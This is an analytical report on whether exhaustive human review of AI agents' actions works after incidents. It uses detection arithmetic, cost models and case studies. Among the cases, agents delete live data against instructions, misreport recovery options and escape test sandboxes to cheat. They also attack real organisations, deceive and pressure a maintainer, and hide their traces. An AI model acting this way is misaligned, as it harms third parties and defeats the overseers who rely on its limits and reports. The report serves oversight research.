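# Exhaustive human review of AI agent output after incidents: why it spreads, how well it lasts, and what could replace it

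## What exhaustive review is and how its performance is measured

Exhaustive review is a rule that a person must check every action an AI agent takes, or every change it makes, before it takes effect. An agent is an AI system that can run commands, edit files or change live systems itself, unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers. Software developers have adopted agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59%, in a smaller follow-up, in April 2026. When an agent does damage, an obvious response is to order people to check everything it does, but whether that is a good response depends on how much the checking catches and how long people can keep it up.

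In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes a case from February 2026. Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was moving a new website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive over from the old computer and did not notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the live course platform's. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying it would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one. Grigorev writes that this "looked logical",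 so he let it run.

The command deleted the database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account. He then added independent backups and deletion protection, and adopted exhaustive review in his one-person organisation. Agents no longer execute Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan by hand and runs every destructive action himself.

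Grigorev agreed in conversation, without a formal request that made the agent stop and wait for his answer. He explains in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks. With the checks on, he would have seen an approval prompt, which stops an agent until a person allows or refuses one action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word with another in a single file. Codex asked permission to run a one-line script that checked that the file existed, made the substitution and searched for both words afterwards. The user chose the "yes" option that also tells Codex not to ask again about that editing command, so one keystroke approved the edit and turned off an unknown number of later prompts.

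### Approving actions, reviewing changes, searching records

People use "human review" to mean at least three different checks, so an order to "review everything" is hard to assess without knowing which one it refers to.

In action approval, a person approves each action before it runs. The closest thing to an exhaustive version in Claude Code is Manual mode, which according to Anthropic's documentation stops before most, but not all, actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Approval is the only one of the three checks that can stop an irreversible act by an agent working directly on live files or systems. Some of these acts, such as leaking a password, can't be undone even with a backup. Irreversible acts are common among the failures that people report. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March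 2026. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss.

Approval is a weak safeguard because the prompt shows a command but not its effects, which are where the harm lies. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that in most products the prompt is a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. If the project contains a malicious component, the command can also copy the user's login key, and the prompt looks the same. Grigorev faced a similar problem, since `terraform destroy` reads the same whether the state file lists a few duplicates or the whole business. He might well have given a formal prompt the same answer.

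Change review happens after the agent has finished a piece of work and before that work goes live. In software, it usually takes place on a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the main code. In this process, called code review, a reviewer reads the changes and accepts, corrects or rejects them. The reviewer sees the whole change, usually with test results, and can keep faulty code from reaching customers. Code review cannot undo what the agent did while writing the code. An agent may delete a folder or read a secret along the way and still submit a pull request with no faults. In 42% of the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify by scope, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets, where a code reviewer would not normally look.

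Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not reliably more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure among the rest was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These are self-reports, which probably overstate how careful people are, if anything. An organisation that requires careful code review cannot assume that it will also get careful action approval.

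In a record search, someone reads logs of what the agent did, looking for harm. This can't prevent the first instance of harm, but it can reveal a leak that nobody noticed, stop ongoing damage, and supply the facts for a repair. Most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed the harm at once, but in the cases where the user's awareness was known, 10% noticed only later and 8% never did. A search also requires records, and only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited agent actions. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute. Where Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted to the harm, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

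In practice, people mix these checks and add others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works and review the result afterwards, and that the amount of scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the stakes. Exhaustive review removes that discretion by requiring a person to check every action or every change. The two versions miss different problems. They also require very different amounts of work, since one session may contain hundreds of actions and end in a single pull request.

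### Catch rate, false alarms and prevalence

Three numbers describe how a reviewer performs on a given stream of items. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops.

The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each check the same 1,000 agent actions, 10 of which are harmful (a prevalence of 1%). Each reviewer stops 30 actions and approves 970.

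| | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 | 21 | 90% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 25 | 50% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

A is excellent and C is useless, but you can't tell which is which from their approval rates. The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code users approve that share of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone isn't evidence of it. In this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, and someone who always pressed "yes" without reading would approve 100%. The two rates are so close because harm is rare.

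The arithmetic is short. Write p for prevalence, H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − [p × H + (1 − p) × F].

The approval rate alone gives one equation with three unknowns. Measuring H requires a set of items already known to be harmful, which ordinary usage figures do not include.

At 1% prevalence, even a very good reviewer is usually wrong when they stop an action. In the table, 21 of the 30 actions that A stops are harmless. Both the reviewer and the colleague whose work was held up will notice.

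These measures also classify every action as either harmful or not, but in real incidents the harm can come from several actions and conditions together. Grigorev's loss required a missing state file, a mode without permission checks, an archive unpacked in the wrong place and a command that he found reasonable. According to Rootly's summary of the interview, no single step looked like the whole disaster at the time. A reviewer who judges one action at a time can be right about nearly all of them and still miss the harm they cause together.

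### Sensitivity and the criterion

If a reviewer's catch rate drops from 84% to 50%, the drop alone does not show whether the reviewer has become worse at recognising danger or merely more reluctant to interrupt. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory applies wherever someone must tell two types of stimulus apart.

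The theory supposes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which one can picture as a point on a scale. Harmless items vary, so their impressions form a bell curve. Harmful items form another bell curve higher up the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer sets a cut-off and stops whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

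d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

"Hit rate" is the theory's term for the catch rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell harmful items from harmless ones.

The criterion is the position of the cut-off, which reflects how readily the reviewer says stop. Measured from the peak of the harmless curve, it is k = −z(false alarm rate), and a reviewer with a higher k needs more convincing before stopping something. Many studies instead report c, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks, which equals k − d′/2. University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching text, explains that separating the criterion from d′ makes it possible to compare how much two methods can discern without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake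 is.

Here are two ways for the same reviewer to go from 84% to 50%, again with 10 harmful actions in 1,000:

| | d′ | k | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 96.9% |
| Sensitivity falls | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 97.2% |
| Criterion rises | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.4% |

In the middle row, the reviewer interrupts about as often as before but picks the wrong things. In the bottom row, the reviewer still recognizes danger as well as before but almost never interrupts. Clearer information or a rest might restore sensitivity in the first case, while a reviewer who has become reluctant to interrupt may need a reason to do so. The problem in the middle row is also harder to notice from outside, because the approval rate has barely changed.

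Real systems can change on both counts at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. Its quick first stage, which has instructions to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage then reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Put through the formula, those figures move d′ from about 2.9 up to about 3.6, and k from 1.4 to 2.7. The full system discriminates better and catches less, because its cut-off has moved further than its sensitivity has improved. (The numbers are rough: the harmful set held only 52 actions.)

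Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer can see. If a harmful command and a harmless one look identical in the prompt, d′ for that pair is zero for anyone who sees only the prompt, however alert or experienced. Telling that person to be more careful can only move the criterion, so they will stop more commands of both kinds.

### Hours, months and years

All of these numbers describe a reviewer at one moment, but an order to review everything has no built-in end. Whether people can sustain the review is three separate questions, because different aspects of it decline at different rates.

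Over the minutes or hours of a single session, a reviewer's attention can lapse. For example, someone who has already answered forty prompts might miss that the forty-first is dangerous. An experiment can measure this directly by comparing catch rates early and late in the session.

Over several months, workload becomes the problem. Agents keep producing actions and pull requests as fast as users request them, and reviewers have other work to do. Reviewers may read faster or reduce the number of items they receive, as the Codex user did by choosing not to be asked again. A catch rate measured only on the items still reviewed doesn't reflect that reduction. If prompts cover 60 of every 100 harmful actions and the reviewer catches 84% of those, the rule stops about 50 of the 100, even though the reviewer is as good as on the first day.

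Over years, the question is whether the organisation keeps the review working. People who remember the incident leave, budgets tighten, and a check can remain in the procedures after it has stopped finding anything. No laboratory session can test for that, and agents are too new to have much of a record. Wu and colleagues' respondents had been using them for a median of 12 months. The evidence on this time scale therefore has to come mostly from older safety checks in workplaces without agents.

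## What organisations did after agent incidents in 2025 and 2026

Grigorev only had to reorganise his own working day to adopt exhaustive review, but a company with thousands of engineers might respond differently. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, companies and laboratories relied mostly on technical limits. Where they added human review, they confined it to particular systems or a fixed period.

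### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

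Lemkin's rule already required exhaustive review, but it seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent, whose commands could still reach the live data. A stricter instruction to ask first would have had the same weakness.

The damage was smaller than it first looked. Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, although the agent had said this would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups and so couldn't direct anyone to it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted.

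Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company changed its product to prevent another one without requiring a person to check more of the agent's actions. According to SaaStr, Masad had announced an automatic separation between the development and live databases within 72 hours. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting their code at risk. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

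Replit set no end date for the separation of databases, and its current documentation still describes it. Once a user publishes an app, the app runs on the production database while the editor keeps using the development one, and this works without anyone having to stay alert.

### AWS and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without human intervention, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

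Amazon replied that the cause was user error. Someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determine what a user or program may do. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

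These accounts are compatible in part, because an agent can choose a destructive plan and an overly permissive role can let it carry the plan out. Amazon disputes what to blame more than what Kiro did. The facts are more clearly in dispute for a second event, another AWS disruption in which the Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

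Amazon says it added numerous safeguards, but the only one it names is mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems. It gave no end date for this requirement. Its wording doesn't make clear whether a colleague must approve each grant of access or each change made with it, and the two would require very different amounts of work. If the colleague checks the grant, the review addresses the fault that Amazon identified, because someone could notice a role with overly broad permissions before any agent used it. People could also do this check far less often than they would have to approve an agent's individual commands.

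### Amazon's retail outages and the 90-day rule

Outages on 2 and 5 March 2026 disrupted customers' orders on Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March when shoppers could not check out or see prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector during one outage, which Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment".

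How much AI contributed to the outages is still disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

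The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's sign-off on all AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* notes that this was the company's second post in three weeks correcting the newspaper. The reported rule is the closest any large organisation in these cases came to exhaustive review, but it would have covered only changes, not the actions an agent takes along the way, and it would have exempted senior engineers' own work.

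Better evidence supports a narrower rule. NDTV, drawing on internal documents reported by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. According to internal documents that Roytburg describes, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had also written about adding "controlled friction" to the most critical parts of the retail experience.

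NDTV's account of the reset and Amazon's denial can both be true. NDTV describes a rule that depends on which system an engineer is changing, whereas Amazon denied having special approval rules for engineers who use AI. For the 335 systems, though, the reset amounted to reviewing every change, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Amazon already had a two-person rule for risky changes, but reportedly the rule was missing in some places and people bypassed it in others. The reset therefore looks more like an attempt to enforce an old rule than a move to a new extreme. If engineers bypassed one required reviewer under ordinary pressure, a requirement for two will need more than an instruction to make them comply.

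The 90 days ran out in June. Nothing public shows whether Amazon let the rule lapse, extended it or made it permanent, or whether the reviewers caught anything. Amazon kept encouraging its engineers to use AI. An October memo, published in Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, told them to work AI into their daily practice "as soon as possible". It also acknowledged that Amazon had sometimes measured teams by throughput, including the number of code changes and reviews, and called such metrics deeply flawed.

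### The laboratories' summer of 2026

The next group of incidents came from tests of how well AI models can hack. AI laboratories run these tests many thousands of times, often with the usual safeguards switched off, to learn what a model can do before they release it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of four other services that OpenAI has not named. According to SecurityBrief US, the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test, and one combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face detected the activity separately.

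OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, were still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that the pause was narrow, since smaller-scale work continued. Machines carry out most of the lasting measures that OpenAI lists in its technical report: network and access limits across its research systems, confined execution, automated security testing, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The company also centralised its incident response.

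OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a check of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its model, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents. In each, Claude had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

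One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, extracting credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before the package registry's automated security removed it. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

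This record search therefore succeeded, but Anthropic used an AI agent to do it, and people could not have done it by reading. At one minute per run, 141,006 runs would take about 2,350 hours, more than a full working year, and the runs behind the incidents each contained 10 to 34 hours of agent activity.

The search was also incomplete. Anthropic later disclosed that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then ran a machine scan over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A team of 75 people would have needed a year to review just the flagged transcripts at a minute each.

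Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly treated the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and that the models had been reckless. This affects the choice of controls, because closing the open connection would have prevented these incidents but would not stop a model from carrying on when some other barrier fails.

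Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company did in the following month. It built a classifier, a type of automated reviewer, that monitors evaluations in real time. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes. It asked outside partners who test models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, and watch each run as it happens. These controls have no expiry date and do not apply to ordinary customers.

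The pauses were shorter. Internal evaluations stopped briefly, and the higher-risk training environments stopped for several weeks. By 31 August most training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still closed, awaiting manual review. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments in April, for other reasons. This response therefore includes exhaustive human review, but a person checks each risky environment before it reopens, not each action an agent takes inside it.

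### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then discovered that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

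In the worst case, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

In this case, a maintainer reviewed a proposed change, withstood a campaign of deception and kept malicious code out of software that others use. That is what supporters of human review hope for, and it counts against any claim that human review of agents' work is worthless. But it is a single catch, and we can't calculate a catch rate without also counting the misses. The conditions also helped. The code came from strangers, so the maintainer had good reason to be wary, whereas an employee reviewing the hundredth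 change from the company's own agent has mostly seen it behave well. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow because it rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer also saw only one part of the agent's activity. Automated monitoring of network traffic alerted AISI three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and manual analysis by experts, which is practical for 122 runs but not for 141,006. AISI is adding fine-grained network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and it now requires a justification for giving agents internet access. It is also auditing its past evaluations.

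### How common is total review?

The table sets out what each organisation is known to have added.

| Organisation | Human review | Other controls | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None announced | Separate databases, better rollback, planning-only mode | Separation still in place |
| AWS | Peer review for production access | Further safeguards, not named | No end date given |
| Amazon retail | Two reviews per change on 335 systems | Documentation of each change | 90 days; outcome not public |
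| OpenAI | No review of every action among its listed measures | Training pause, network limits, monitoring | Two weeks for part of the pause; controls open-ended |
| Anthropic | Manual review of some training environments | Pauses, blocking classifier, stronger sandboxes | Pauses of weeks; controls open-ended |
| AISI | Expert review of 122 past runs | Network controls, live monitoring | Review done once; controls open-ended |

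None of the six is known to have ordered people to check everything its agents do. The closest was senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes at Amazon, a rule the company denies. Grigorev's rule is stricter than any of these, but it covers only one person's infrastructure. On this evidence, the claim that organisations typically switch to total manual review after an incident is wrong, or at least badly overstated.

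Amazon added a human check after both of its incidents, which were less than three months apart, even though it attributed the first to a permissions error that a technical limit could also address. Extra sign-off is quick to announce and needs no new software. However, Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer argues human approval breaks down with repetition.

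These cases are also a skewed sample. Replit, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell agents, and a public order to check every action would make their products look bad. Their engineers can build a classifier or split a database in days, which a small firm that only uses agents may be unable to do. Such a firm might well tell its staff to check everything, and it would have little reason to publish the instruction. The laboratory incidents occurred in tests that run by the thousand, too many for people to realistically check every action by hand.

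The sample is also confined to software. A law firm that has filed a brief with invented citations can require a person to check every citation in future, because each brief has a limited number and looking them up is little work compared with the damage another false one could do. Such a rule could be common among law firms even if it is rare among software companies. An open-source project with a few volunteers might go further and refuse agents' contributions altogether, since a ban takes less of their time than reading everything agents submit. The six responses above don't show how often either happens.

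## When tighter review is an overcorrection

Tighter review is an overcorrection when its burden outweighs the harm it prevents, or when it lowers safety overall. How strict or broad a rule is isn't enough to tell whether it is an overcorrection. Grigorev's exhaustive review of his own agents may be very little burden to him, while the burden of Amazon's narrower 90-day rule may have outweighed its benefits.

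To judge an order to tighten review fairly, we have to use what the organisation knew when it gave the order. Later events are a poor guide because harmful changes are rare. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful and a team makes 300 changes in the quarter after an incident. Even with no review, the team has a 74% chance of making no harmful changes that quarter. A quarter without harmful changes under a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked, and a second incident would not prove that a manager was wrong to decline to add a rule.

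### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories had to decide how much to inspect long before AI agents existed. W. Edwards Deming was an American statistician whose methods Japanese manufacturers adopted after 1950. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (1989), the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, he asks what a factory should do with a supplier's parts when some of them are defective.

Inspecting one part costs k₁. If a defective part gets through, the finished product fails its test, and taking it apart, repairing it and testing it again costs k₂. When a share p of the parts is defective, inspecting everything costs k₁ per part, and inspecting nothing costs p × k₂ per part on average. (The factory has to replace bad parts either way, so that cost cancels out.) The cheaper policy is to

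inspect everything if p > k₁ / k₂, and nothing if p < k₁ / k₂.

In a stable process, nothing distinguishes one uninspected part from another, so either all of them are worth inspecting or none are.

Deming describes a television maker that tested every incoming circuit, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were bad, and replacing a bad one later cost about $30, so testing them all would have saved money only if more than one in 100 were bad. The firm was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit and nearly $18 per television, close to a tenth of the manufacturing cost. The same calculation can also justify checking everything. At a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and about one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. Checking them all would save money if more than one in 2,000 contained an error, so Deming recommended it.

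The rule assumes that inspection finds the defect. Deming admits that people checking transactions may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. Reviewers of agents' work miss things too, so the rule needs a catch rate, written d here. If L is the loss averted when a reviewer stops a harmful item and c is the cost of one review, review pays when

p × d × L > c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for people who check what software has read from financial documents. In Deming's bank, a checker who finds half the errors saves 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 = $0.25 per transaction, which is also the cost of the check. Full inspection, which had looked clearly worthwhile, therefore only breaks even.

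As an example with invented figures, suppose a software team spends $75 of an engineer's time on each review, a harmful change costs $20,000, and the reviewer catches 30% of harmful changes. If 2% of changes are harmful, a review averts $120 of loss on average, so reviewing every change is worth the cost. If 0.2% are harmful, a review averts only $12, and the team loses an average of $63 per review. The table gives the average loss averted per review for other combinations.

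| Share of changes that are harmful | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $120 | $240 | $400 |
| 1% | $60 | $120 | $200 |
| 0.2% | $12 | $24 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $6 | $12 | $20 |

At 0.2%, even a perfect reviewer would not prevent enough damage to justify the $75 review, so telling people to concentrate harder would not make the order worthwhile. The team would have to make reviews cheaper, or reserve them for changes that are more likely to be harmful or would do more damage.

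### What the formula leaves out

An order to review everything can lower the catch rate, which the formula treats as fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones. Suppose a team reviews only its 100 riskiest changes, five of which are harmful, and catches 60% of the harmful ones, or three. A new order then adds 900 routine changes, about two of which are harmful, and the hurried reviewers catch only 30% of all the harmful changes. They now read ten times as many changes but stop about two harmful ones instead of three.

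Delay is another uncounted harm, because a fix for a security hole has to wait in the same queue as everything else. Reviewers also stop harmless changes and sometimes introduce errors of their own.

Irreversible harm is a reason for tighter review. L is an average, and an average can hide a small chance of ruin. Deming concedes that the future business a firm loses through a dissatisfied customer may be enormous and is impossible to estimate. If 0.2% of changes are harmful and review catches 30% of them, a $75 review is worth its cost once the average loss passes $125,000. Destroying a customer database could easily cost more than that. If the loss would close the firm, comparing averages is the wrong method, because the firm would not survive to benefit from savings on later changes. This is a strong reason to review changes that could destroy the database, but not corrections to the help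 pages.

Review may also deter carelessness, but it could instead encourage it. Someone who knows that a colleague will read a change may test it more thoroughly first, or may leave the testing to the colleague. A clearer benefit is that each review provides a little information about how common harm is. Deming writes that near the break-even point, where the two policies cost about the same, he would inspect everything to gather information as fast as possible.

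Finally, the formula compares review only with doing nothing. A review rule can pass the test and still be the wrong choice if removing an agent's permission to delete a live database would avert the same loss for less.

### How far one incident should move the estimate

An incident should raise an organisation's estimate of p, but by how much depends on how much evidence the organisation already had. A standard way to model this is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Roughly speaking, it treats prior knowledge as if the organisation had already seen a harmful actions and b harmless ones, which gives an estimate of a / (a + b). After n more actions, f of them harmful, the estimate becomes

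(a + f) / (a + b + n).

A team with a long record starts from Beta(1, 999), an estimated failure rate of 0.1%. After one failure in 500 further actions, the estimate is 2 / 1,500, or 0.13%, so the incident has hardly changed it. A second team starts from Beta(0.1, 99.9), which gives the same 0.1% estimate but rests on a tenth as much evidence. One failure in its first 10 actions raises the estimate to 1.1 / 110, or 1%.

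If these estimates applied to the changes priced above, the value of a review would rise from $6 to $8 for the first team and from $6 to $60 for the second. Even $60 is less than the $75 a review costs, but the second team's reviews would be worth their cost if the reviewer caught 40% instead of 30%.

Organisations that use agents are closer to the second team. Their records are short, and a new model or set of permissions makes those records less relevant. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* explains that zero errors in n independent trials leaves a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. By that rule, 500 clean actions can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. It can therefore be reasonable to raise the estimated error rate sharply after an early failure. But an estimate based on a short record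 also comes down more easily. After 990 further actions without a failure, the second team would be back at 0.1%.

This arithmetic is easy to misuse in two ways. The first is to count another company's incident as one failure in ten of your own agents' actions. That would be a serious mistake, because the incident reached the news for being dramatic, and nobody reports how many harmless actions agents took elsewhere that day. The second is to base the case for further review on the risk that existed before the repair instead of the risk that remains. With Grigorev's new backups and deletion protection, for example, the same command would now do much less damage.

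### Why organisations may tighten further than this

Some of the best evidence that managers overreact comes from a study of hurricanes. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) looked at American firms that were near a disaster area but had not been hit themselves. A hurricane strike does not make another one more likely, so these firms had learned nothing new about their risk. Their managers still raised cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, about $15 million on average, compared with firms farther away. The extra cash built up over four quarters and disappeared over the following year.

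The managers did not keep the extra cash long enough to suggest that they were correcting an earlier underestimate of hurricane risk. A year or two without a hurricane is little evidence about such a rare event, so a correction should have lasted many years. The reaction was costly too, since Dessaint and Matray found that investors placed a lower value on the additional cash. They also found that American firms in earthquake zones raised their cash holdings after violent earthquakes abroad, which makes local economic disruption an unlikely explanation.

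Professional investors show a similar pattern. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers near a disaster avoided stocks from the area much more than distant managers did. The difference faded with time and distance, and better local information did not explain it. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) is closer to the question of new rules because it examines shareholder votes. Across 357,649 votes, funds in hurricane-hit areas became more likely to support environmental proposals at firms the hurricane had not touched.

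None of these studies measured review of agents' work, and holding too much cash is a different mistake from checking too many changes. But the studies make it plausible that a vivid incident leads managers to tighten review more than the evidence warrants. The problem is worse for review because a firm can run down its spare cash without anyone admitting a mistake, while a review rule usually stays until someone proposes removing it.

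Social pressure can add to the effect of a vivid incident. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, describe "availability cascades", in which people voice alarm partly to stay in good standing with others, and activists use the publicity to advance their agendas. They accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. Incentives inside a company probably work the same way. Everyone can see a new sign-off rule, but the thousands of small delays it causes are harder to notice. If a second incident follows, a manager who added the rule is easier to defend than one who decided against it. This is an inference that the hurricane studies do not test.

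Research on governments describes both hasty reform and inaction after disasters. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* reports that the policy scholars Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that lawmakers often enact reforms hastily after disasters, and that these reforms can contribute to later disasters. *Policy Shock*, a book on responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that responses range from stricter standards to cosmetic measures that disguise inaction, so governments sometimes do too little. Company responses in 2025 and 2026 also varied.

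### A blanket rule while the cause is unknown

Checking everything for a few weeks after an incident can still be the right decision, even if it would be wasteful as a permanent policy. The cause may not be known yet, so nobody can say which changes are risky or what p is.

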